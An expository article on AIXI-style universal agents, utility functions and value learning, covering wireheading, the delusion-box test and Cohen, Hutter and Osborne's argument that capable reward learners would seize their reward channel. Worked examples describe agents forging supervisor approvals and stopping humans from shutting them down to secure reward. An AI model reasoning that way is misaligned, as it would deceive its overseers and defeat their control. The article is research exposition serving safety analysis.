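# Utility functions and value learning in place of reward for universal agents

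## The universal reward maximizer and the parts a designer can change

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts with almost no knowledge of its environment and learns to do well in any environment a computer could simulate. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learner. At every step it receives a number, called the reward, and chooses actions to maximize the expected total reward. Researchers have since studied what could replace the reward. Some proposals give the agent a utility function, a rule the agent itself uses to assign a number to a course of events or a state of the world. Others have the agent infer the utility function from evidence, which is called value learning.

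Nobody can build AIXI, but it is useful as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The paper describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Another agent may well collect more reward in a particular environment.

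### The loop and the agent's belief

In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward can be very sparse. In chess, it might be $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 at all other times. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy maps each history to the next action. Universal agents use the whole history because they do not assume, as textbook reinforcement learning often does, that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future.

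An earlier paper, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), models the loop between agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes and has a private work tape that the other cannot inspect. Hutter breaks this symmetry by splitting the agent's percept in two and calling one part the reward, because humans will eventually be part of the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong. The reward therefore arrives by the same route as the agent's other inputs but has a special place in its objective.

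If the designer knew the environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of search. Since the designer does not, the agent needs a belief that covers a very broad class of possibilities. An environment hypothesis is a program, or more generally a probability rule, that determines which percepts follow which actions. The agent's belief is a weighted sum over all such hypotheses, the universal mixture, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write in this way:

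$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ assigns to the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The weights $w_\nu$ are positive and sum to at most 1. A hypothesis may stop producing percepts and so leave some probability unassigned, a gap called the semimeasure loss. One can also build the mixture directly from programs. Each program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the probability of a percept sequence is the total weight of the programs that output it when given the agent's actions. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

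The weights favor simpler programs. Suppose a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both reproduce the history so far. The shorter one has eight times the weight, and so eight times the influence on the agent's predictions. If the next percept contradicts the shorter program but not the longer one, the shorter one's weight drops to zero, and the agent keeps using the longer one along with all the others that still fit. Such an agent learns only by eliminating programs in this way. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

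### AIXI in one formula

With the belief in place, Hutter can state the whole agent in a line. For an agent that lives for $m$ cycles, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer that runs the program $q$ on the agent's actions.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. For any complete sequence of actions and percepts, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those percepts, including the ones the agent has already received. The bracket is the reward still to come in that sequence. The alternating maxima and sums then work backwards from the end of the agent's life. In the last cycle, they select the action with the highest average reward over the percepts that might follow. In the cycle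 before, they do the same, assuming that the last action will be the best one, and so on back to the present. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, given that it will go on choosing in the same way. The expectation runs over all programs that fit the history, and shorter programs count for more. A chess program that searches a game tree has the same structure, except that it assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, where AIXI takes an average over percepts.

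The fixed lifetime $m$ is only one way to set how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter also allow a discount function, a list of factors $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ with a finite sum. The agent then maximizes the expected value of $\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \cdots$ over an unlimited future. This choice can change which action the agent takes. Suppose one action brings a reward of 0.3 in the first cycle, another brings 0.9 in the third, and neither brings any other reward. An agent with a lifetime of three cycles and no discounting takes the second action. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the first is worth 0.15 and the second about 0.11, so the agent takes the first. As Genewein and colleagues point out, no single discounting scheme is correct for tasks without an end, so someone has to choose one.

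So a designer can change more than one part of this agent. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the parts explicit. Once the possible actions and observations are given, their agent needs a prior $\rho$ over environment programs, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history, and a horizon function $w$ that weights utility at different times. The value of a history $h$ at time $t$ is then

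$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the history and $v_t(ha)$, the value of taking action $a$ next, is the average value of the histories that may result, with probabilities from $\rho$. AIXI is the special case in which $\rho$ gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, $u(h)$ is simply the latest reward, and $w$ is 1 up to some fixed distance ahead and 0 beyond. These are the three choices: what the agent believes, what it scores, and how it looks ahead. Ring and Orseau kept the same scheme and put other things in the place of reward, for instance the correctness of the agent's predictions, to find out which agents would use a "delusion box" that rewrites their own inputs. Most of the work on alternatives to reward likewise leaves the belief alone and changes what the agent scores.

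### Why designers use reward

One large advantage of reward is that nobody has to write down the goal. Hutter's 2003 paper starts from the observation that, except in special cases, designers know neither the right utility function nor the environment in advance. Reward makes up for the unknown utility function, as the universal mixture does for the unknown environment. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) explain that the principal, the person or body whose goals the agent should serve, only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are with the results.

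A utility function requires much more from the designers. They have to specify it, and it is far from clear how to do that for an aim such as making humans happy. Because the agent evaluates the function, the function also has to take the agent's internal description of the world as input. If the designers cannot interpret that description, as in a neural network, they may be unable to write a good function even when they know what they want.

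Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that all that people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward signal that the agent receives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, notes that the theorems in this area typically rest on Markov assumptions that universal agents drop, so the conjecture remains open for agents like AIXI. Even if reward can express a goal perfectly, the goal still has to reach the agent as a signal, and that signal is part of the world that the agent acts on.

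### The chess player and its sensor

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that receives a high reward for winning and a low one for losing. This works well for an agent of moderate ability, because the only way it can find to get the high reward is to win. A much more capable agent can also predict what happens to the wiring that carries its reward. It can find a sequence of actions that alters the reward sensor so that it reports a win from then on, regardless of the state of the game. Beating a strong opponent is uncertain, so the agent alters the sensor, which guarantees the high reward.

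This is wireheading, which means getting a high score by controlling the signal or the evidence instead of bringing about what the signal should track. It can happen without any fault in the agent's learning or planning. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents a software demonstration of agents in the AIXI family, including a small wireheading example, and calls the behaviour almost by definition the most rational course for a reward maximizer. Hutter was less sure in 2012. He judged that a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not hack its reward system, since it would die and so collect little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. His reason holds only where taking over the signal shortens the agent's life. It does not apply to a chess player that alters its sensor and keeps its power supply running, because that agent would lose no future reward.

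An agent with the same abilities could instead have a utility function that assigns a high number to winning positions on the board and a low number to losing ones. This agent can predict the effect of altering the sensor just as well, and it predicts that the position on the board would stay the same. The alteration would not increase its utility, so it goes on playing. Everitt and Hutter compare the two designs to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a person the most pleasant delusions in exchange for losing contact with the real world. Only the reward maximizer would enter the machine.

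However, no agent in this framework can score the board directly, because it has only percepts and a model built from them. If its utility function scores a camera image of the board, the agent can get a perfect score by putting a picture of a won game in front of the camera. The contrast between the two chess players holds only if the second agent scores the position in its model, and if the model has a part that corresponds to the position.

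Wireheading also differs from the more familiar problem of a badly chosen reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes interference with how rewards are computed or observed from cases where the measurement works as designed but captures the objective poorly, as when a game-playing program finds a bug that inflates its score. The distinction is not always clear. One of the paper's examples of reward hacking is a robot gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object, which looks much like interference with an observation. The distinction still matters for design because a better reward function might fix the inflated score, but no reward function helps once the agent controls the reward it receives.

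### What the model leaves out

Two idealizations hold throughout this theory. The first is unlimited computation. Hutter defends this assumption by arguing that it leaves much of the problem unsolved. It makes optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what that task is. Because it assumes unlimited computation, AIXI is a definition and not an algorithm. In 2012 Hutter described the finite-lifetime formula as limit-computable, which means that some program could output a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable under the usual definition of its value. They also showed that a version with a modified definition is limit-computable if it may choose an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Part of the difficulty is determining whether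 two actions have exactly the same value.

The other idealization is that the agent sits outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to consider what the game might do to their brain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say more exactly that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI also lies outside the class of environments it considers, since those are computable and it is not. A real machine has neither kind of separation from the world. There have been several attempts to remove this idealization, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which Genewein and colleagues credit with extending the theory to embedded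 agents that can reason about other universal agents.

For the chess player, the separation between agent and environment offers less protection than it seems to, because the reward sensor is part of the environment. Some of the programs in the universal mixture describe a world in which a certain series of actions leads to maximum reward in every later cycle, and an agent with evidence for such a program can plan accordingly. However, plain AIXI cannot represent a change to its own code.

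### The order of the designer's choices

A designer who removes the reward term must first decide what the new utility function applies to, because later decisions depend on it. The function can score the history, which the agent knows with certainty, or the world as the agent models it. The second option is closer to what people care about, but the designer must then find the relevant things inside a model the agent learned by itself. In either case, the function must also stay intact in an agent that can rewrite its own program.

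If the designer cannot write down the utility function, the agent can be a value learner, which assigns a probability to each candidate utility function and updates it as evidence comes in. This recovers much of the convenience of reward but also some of its weakness, since the agent may tamper with the evidence about its goal to end up with one that is easier to satisfy. A value learner therefore needs a rule against such tampering. With that rule, the reward signal can return as evidence about the true utility function, and the designer has to ask how well the agent copes when part of that evidence is false. A designer who has no confidence in any of these approaches can keep the reward and restrict the agent in other ways, by shortening the time over which it plans or by limiting how far it may depart from what a human mentor would do.

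## Testing whether an agent would rather control its inputs than the world

The chess player in the previous section happens to be able to reach its reward sensor. A fair comparison of designs requires giving each agent the same opportunity to falsify its inputs and determining whether its objective favors doing so. The standard test is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau introduced in 2011.

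### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a box that stands between that world and the agent. The action at step $t$ has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The second part, $a^e_t$, goes to the inner environment and has its usual effects there. The first part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends back. If the inner environment emits $o^e_t$, the agent receives

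$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start the box runs the identity function, which leaves every observation as it is. The inner environment cannot read the program.

The agent has to learn from experience that one part of its output controls what it will see next. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for $P(DB)$, its probability that the environment contains a delusion box, to be as high as their argument requires.

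For a reward maximizer, the box closely matches the experiment that gave wireheading its name, in which rats pressed a bar that sent current into the reward center of their brains. The match is less exact for an agent without a reward signal, but Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards the box as a natural way to extend the idea to these agents. Even if the word "wireheading" is reserved for rewards, the designer would still have an agent that falsifies its observations instead of doing its job.

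Ring and Orseau apply the test to four agents. All four use the value formula from the previous section and differ only in the utility function $u$ and the horizon function $w(t,k)$, where $t$ is the present time and $k$ is the time of the utility.

| Agent | Utility of a history $h$ | Weight on time $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next $m$ steps, then 0 |
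| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$, so each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next $m$ steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environment programs that still fit the history | 1 at exactly $m$ steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

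### The reward-seeking agent

The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to overwrite the reward with 1, the maximum, at every step. Whether it does depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Below, $P$ stands for $P(DB)$, $\bar r$ is the average reward per step the agent expects if it leaves the box alone, and all values are averages per step.

Suppose the agent sends the overwriting program. If the box exists, it receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, the worst that can happen is that it receives nothing. The value of trying is therefore at least

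$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P\cdot 1 + (1-P)\cdot 0 = P$$

Now suppose it acts honestly. If the box exists, it expects $\bar r$. If there is no box, the best that can happen is a reward of 1 at every step. The value of honest action is at most

$$v_{\text{no}} \le P\,\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is certain to use the box once the lower bound on the first value exceeds the upper bound on the second, that is, once $P > 1 - P(1-\bar r)$. Collecting the terms in $P$ gives $P(2-\bar r) > 1$, and so

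$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If an agent expects to average 0.6 from honest work, the threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. At $P = 0.75$ the box is worth at least 0.75 to it and honest work at most 0.70, so it uses the box. If an agent expects to average 0.9, the threshold is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. At $P = 0.75$ this agent may still act honestly, because honest work could be worth as much as 0.925. At $P = 0.95$ the box is worth at least 0.95 and honest work at most 0.905, so this agent also uses the box.

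Raising the agent's honest average reward $\bar r$ delays its use of the box but does not rule it out. For any $\bar r$ below 1, the threshold is also below 1, and further evidence about the box can push $P$ above it. When $\bar r$ is 0.99, for example, the threshold is about 0.99. An agent has nothing to gain from the box only if it already expects the maximum reward at every step.

Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box *no later than* this threshold, because both bounds favor honest behavior. An agent that expects the same average $\bar r$ whether or not a box exists would compare $P$ with $\bar r$ directly, so with $\bar r = 0.6$ it would switch at 0.6 instead of the formula's 0.71. If sending the program also lost no reward in a world without a box, the agent could keep working honestly while it tried, and any positive probability would be enough.

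### Agents that pursue goals or predictions

The goal-seeking agent still uses the box, even though it has no reward signal to overwrite and evaluates its utility function itself. That function checks whether the observations so far satisfy a goal.

Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. Since each step of delay halves the value, programming the box to show the short sequence is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$, and honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

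$$P > 2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

Suppose the goal is to see a message that reports a win at chess, and an honest win takes 40 moves. The box can show the message in one step, so the threshold is $2^{-39}$, about two in a trillion. If a stricter goal function requires images of a complete legal game, the box can show an opponent who blunders into checkmate on the fourth move, which raises the threshold only to $2^{-36}$. Under this condition, the agent has no reason to cheat if the honest route is already as short as the forgery. Otherwise, the harder the real task, the less evidence of a box the agent needs before it abandons the task. Removing the reward signal helps very little here, because the utility function still depends only on observations.

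The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next input correctly, and the easiest input to predict is one that it has written itself. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight of the programs that fitted the history until then, so a predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it settles on the true program $q$, or about 100 errors if $q$ has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$. The set of all programs that contain a delusion box weighs more than any single member. If the set weighs $2^{-10}$, the agent makes only about 10 errors before it concludes that its world contains a box. Once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent sets the box to produce a constant stream of zeros and never has to learn the other details of its world.

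These two agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeking agent only has to falsify the reward and can leave the rest of the observation intact. Because it can still see the world and plan, it is the most worrying of the three for anyone who might want to take the box away.

### The agent that seeks knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent is close to the opposite of the prediction-seeking one. It gets a higher score when $\rho(h)$ is lower, so it looks for observations that rule out as many environment programs as possible. (Its utility lies between $-1$ and 0. Adding 1 would bring it into the usual range without changing any decision.)

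A small case shows why the box is a poor source of such observations. Suppose there are eight programs, each with weight 1/8, and six of them contain a box. The agent requests a sequence from the box and receives it. The two programs without a box predicted something else, so they are ruled out and $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 0.75. The six remaining programs all predict that the agent will see exactly what it requests, so further requests cannot distinguish them. The agent has to observe the inner environment to do that, which could reduce $\rho(h)$ to 1/8. The agent may well use the box once to find out whether it exists, so Ring and Orseau claim only that it will not use the box *consistently*.

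In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

The claim holds only if the programs in the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, a condition Hibbard states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Otherwise, the agent could set the box to produce random digits. Each random binary digit eliminates about half of the deterministic programs that still fit the agent's observations, so its score keeps improving although it learns nothing about the world. The same thing can happen without a box. Orseau told MIRI that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments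 and might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

In deterministic environments, the agent does what its designer intended. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. This means roughly that in the long run it does as well by its own standard as an agent that knew the environment from the start. AIXI has no such guarantee. Semimeasure loss, the probability that a hypothesis leaves unassigned, can create an exception even in deterministic environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two environments that only one action can distinguish. An agent that does not correct for the missing probability may fail to seek that knowledge.

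Changing what counts as knowledge fixed the problem with noise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which look for percepts that their belief $\xi$ makes improbable and score them by $-\log\xi$, from information-seeking agents, which score the expected change in their beliefs about which environment they are in. Suppose a screen shows one of 256 patterns at random, with equal probability under every hypothesis the agent holds. An entropy-seeking agent gets 8 bits each time it looks, but an information-seeking agent gets nothing, because no pattern favors one hypothesis over another. Opening a door next to the screen would decide between two equally probable hypotheses, which is worth 1 bit, once, to either agent. The entropy-seeking agent therefore keeps watching the screen, while the information-seeking agent opens the door. For the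 same reason, an information-seeking agent gains nothing from a box that produces random digits once it knows how the box works.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, defined an information-seeking agent for any countable class of random environments. They showed that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps, where there is nothing more to learn. A prediction-seeking agent might prefer such a trap, because a world where nothing ever changes is perfectly predictable.

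The test with the box shows that a knowledge-seeking agent keeps looking at the real world, but not what it will do there. In front of a chessboard, it would play whatever moves taught it the most, and it would have no reason to win. Ring and Orseau's conclusion that such an agent may be the best suited to implement an artificial general intelligence therefore does not follow from the test. Orseau presents it as an advantage that the agent is completely autonomous and needs no teacher, but such an agent also has no input through which a principal could tell it what to want. The lack of such an input is a large part of why nothing in the environment can fake its score.

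Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the utility and horizon functions of knowledge-seeking agents are too specialized, since people will want to build agents for many purposes. He later added that these agents' search for knowledge can have harmful side effects. An agent that benefits from better observations has reason to acquire more sensors and computing power, and to uncover information that others want to keep secret. A pure knowledge-seeker's utility function does not penalize experiments that hurt people. Hibbard did find a limited use for this utility function as a training goal, which an agent could follow while it learns its environment and then replace with the goal its designers want.

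### How strong the results are

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" to avoid claiming theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments, though they look formal, are not complete proofs. One gap is the assumption about exploration. The argument describes what the agent does once $P$ reaches the threshold, but it does not prove that a particular agent will gather the evidence to get there. Another gap is that the claim about knowledge-seeking covers only an idealized version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

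Hibbard points out that the arguments work for any prior over environments and do not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs. A designer therefore cannot expect to fix the problem by changing how the agent forms its beliefs. The arguments do assume that the agent's own program cannot be modified. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in the second half of their paper, where agents can rewrite their own code.

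### Applying the test to a new design

The first step is to list every input to the utility function and let the delusion box alter all those that come from outside the agent, including human approval, instructions and corrections as well as camera images. Everitt and Hutter use a narrower version, in which each state of the world has its own delusion function that converts the reward the principal gives into the reward the agent observes. This version is enough for a design in which only the reward can be false. If a designer exempts a channel because it seems secure, a good result holds only while the agent cannot reach that channel.

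The next step is to use the agent's current utility function to compare the best it can do with and without the box. Suppose an assistant scores 1 for each day its log contains an approval message from its supervisor, and honest work earns approval on 80 percent of days. The design has no reward signal, but the box can write the message, so the earlier formula applies with $\bar r = 0.8$. The assistant forges its approvals once it is about 83 percent sure that it can. Hibbard's answer to the test is essentially to have the utility function score the supervisor's actual opinion instead, as represented in the agent's model of the world. A forged message would then not raise the score, provided the model was accurate.

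The same calculation shows what a penalty can do. Suppose that every step with the box costs the agent $c$, whether or not the box turns out to exist. The value of trying falls to at least $P - c$, and the condition becomes

$$P > \frac{1+c}{2-\bar r}$$

The right-hand side reaches 1 when $c = 1-\bar r$. The assistant would need a penalty of 0.2 per day, and an agent with an honest average of 0.6 would need 0.4. The penalty must also be one the box cannot alter. If it is deducted from the observed reward, the agent programs the box to remove the deduction.

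The analysis so far assumes agents that plan perfectly, and a trained system may do worse than the calculation predicts. In late 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) then tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks. The agents received a signal for having their needs met, which they could also fill up themselves, and the researchers had proved a limit on the total reward it could provide. Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting they checked, but the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, and they did worse than agents without the signal. A modest penalty for resetting the signal restored performance on the task. The study covered only two tasks, and nine of its preregistered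 hypotheses failed, but the result is a reason to test the trained agent on a working version of the box even when the calculation is favorable.

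## The argument that capable reward learners will interfere with their reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to find the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a capable agent will have its own reasons to explore, because it can't tell from its past rewards what it is being rewarded for.

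### Two explanations of the same rewards

Cohen sets out the argument with a thought experiment in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. This removes the usual worry that the designers have chosen a poor measure. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

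One hypothesis is that the agent's reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, but "box hypothesis" and "camera hypothesis" are easier to keep apart. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed equally well. Under the box hypothesis, the agent can raise its reward only by improving the world, but under the camera hypothesis, it can do so by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

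The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by trying the paper once. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper shows 1, a reward of 0.6 would refute the camera hypothesis and a reward of 1 would refute the box hypothesis. Because the reward travels through the camera, the agent receives 1, and the designers cannot arrange for it to receive 0.6 instead. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent may conclude that the humans were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

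### When the experiment pays

Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only $p = 0.01$ and plans for $N = 1000$ more rewards. Honest work earns an average of $h = 0.6$ per step under either hypothesis. Permanently covering the lens earns 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, but only 0.2 if the box hypothesis is true, because the agent then neglects the world. The test with the paper reduces the agent's total reward by $c = 2$.

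| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | $600$ |
| Cover the lens without a test | $0.01 \cdot 1000 + 0.99 \cdot 200 = 208$ |
| Test first, then follow the better plan | $0.01 \cdot 1000 + 0.99 \cdot 600 - 2 = 602$ |

The agent runs the test, although it is 99 percent sure that the test will only confirm what it already believes. Compared with honest work, testing pays when

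$$p\,N\,(1-h) > c$$

With these numbers, an agent that plans for more than 500 rewards runs the test. An agent that plans for only five would give up 2 to gain 0.02 on average, so it does not run the test.

This calculation assumes that nobody stops the agent. Suppose instead that an attempt to seize the camera succeeds with probability $q$, and that otherwise people switch the agent off and it receives nothing more. Seizing the camera is then worth $qN$ where honest work is worth $hN$, and the condition becomes

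$$p\,N\,(q-h) > c$$

At $q = 0.7$, the test is worthwhile only if the agent plans for more than 2000 rewards. At $q = 0.6$ or below, the agent works honestly whatever it believes about the camera.

### The six assumptions

In a later essay, Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, goes through the six assumptions behind the argument one at a time. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

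1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably does not have a large prior bias toward the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and it is cheap under both.
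5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to an agent that runs the experiment and then maximizes the number the camera sees. Adding assumptions 5 and 6 leads to disaster. An agent that has secured the maximum reward with a probability of $1-10^{-6}$ can still do better by raising it to $1-10^{-7}$, for example by building a defense against comets. It never has reason to stop increasing its security. This would take energy that people need to grow food, and people would lose the competition for it. Cohen and Hutter concluded, in an article that The Decoder republished, that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

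One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea asked why the agent would do more than overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that overwriting the cell is not enough under any hypothesis, because people would notice and shut the computer down. The agent would also have to stop them. For the same reason, he expects an agent that cannot yet keep control to avoid any tampering that people would notice. He also doubts that other advanced agents could act as guards, because they would take control of their own rewards if they could, and a more capable agent could offer to arrange this for them.

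### Which assumptions carry the weight

Cohen estimated how likely each assumption is to fail among very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to make it fail. The estimates are his own judgments, not measurements, and he deliberately erred on the side of optimism. He gave a 40 percent chance that rational planning fails in at least 40 percent of these agents, a 30 percent chance that experiments that sacrifice little reward are unavailable to at least 30 percent of them, and a 25 percent chance that at least 35 percent have the large bias toward the box hypothesis. He gave each of the other three assumptions a 15 percent chance or less of failing, and in much smaller shares of agents.

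AIXI satisfies the assumptions about hypotheses and rational planning by definition. Its mixture contains every computable hypothesis about where the reward comes from, and its formula accounts for what the agent would learn from each action. Whether AIXI has a large bias toward the box hypothesis depends on the length of the programs. In the worked case, odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a camera program that is almost 7 bits longer than the box program. If it were 30 bits longer, $p$ would be about one in a billion, and the agent would have to plan for more than five billion rewards for the test to be worthwhile. Program length depends on the choice of universal computer, so the definition of AIXI alone does not determine whether the bias is large.

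Cohen accepts that the bias can be large. For an agent that has only ever played chess, the hypothesis that winning brings reward is very simple. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. Such an agent would never make a move to test the alternative. He expects the gap in complexity to be much smaller for an agent that does economically useful work in the real world, since it needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway.

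One interviewer suggested teaching the agent the difference by holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this message also has to take a physical form, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This version fits the new data and is only slightly more complicated. Many such measures together might make the hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

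The assumption that the agent loses little by experimenting depends mostly on how far ahead the agent plans, as the worked case shows. It also fails for an agent that has stopped learning, because such an agent cannot use the result. Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning and plan for the long term, but this prediction is not part of the mathematics. His proposals for safer agents each break one of the assumptions, for instance by shortening the planning horizon or making the agent pessimistic about untested actions.

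### Agents that infer their goal from human behavior

The argument applies to any agent whose observations inform it about its goal, so removing the reward signal is not enough to escape it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes what people do, infers what goal would explain their actions, and pursues that goal. A machine has to record the actions and pass them on, so there are again two hypotheses. The people may have acted to bring about things that are good for them, or to make human-like actions appear in the machine's records, since everything they did also reliably had that effect. An agent that adopts the second hypothesis would take over the machine and keep feeding it human-like actions.

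The second hypothesis seems a far-fetched explanation of why people do things, and Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent might well consider it implausible from the start, so the argument is weaker here than for reward. The argument does not apply to an agent that already has a correct model of its environment, such as a chess program with the rules built in, but nobody can write such a model of the real world.

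Wyeth and Hutter cite the 2022 argument as a reason to extend AIXI beyond reward. They write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose.

### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

AIXI maximizes reward because its formula contains the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that this reasoning does not apply to the systems developers train. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably picks reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing its task. Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a neural network, strengthening the computations that led to the reward. This does not imply that the network represents the reward or aims for it.

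Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were about trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but if training has only strengthened its tendency to deal with trash, it has no evident reason to seize the button. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without having it plan with a model of the world. This excludes AIXI and other agents that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

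Cohen replies with a task in which an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, test its guesses, and then do whatever raises the score. Whether or not this counts as "wanting reward", the agent is using an observation as information about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also thinks part of the disagreement is verbal. In his terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is certain of the box hypothesis. He agrees that such agents are possible but maintains that they need a very large bias, which is unlikely in an agent that has to work out new tasks as they come up.

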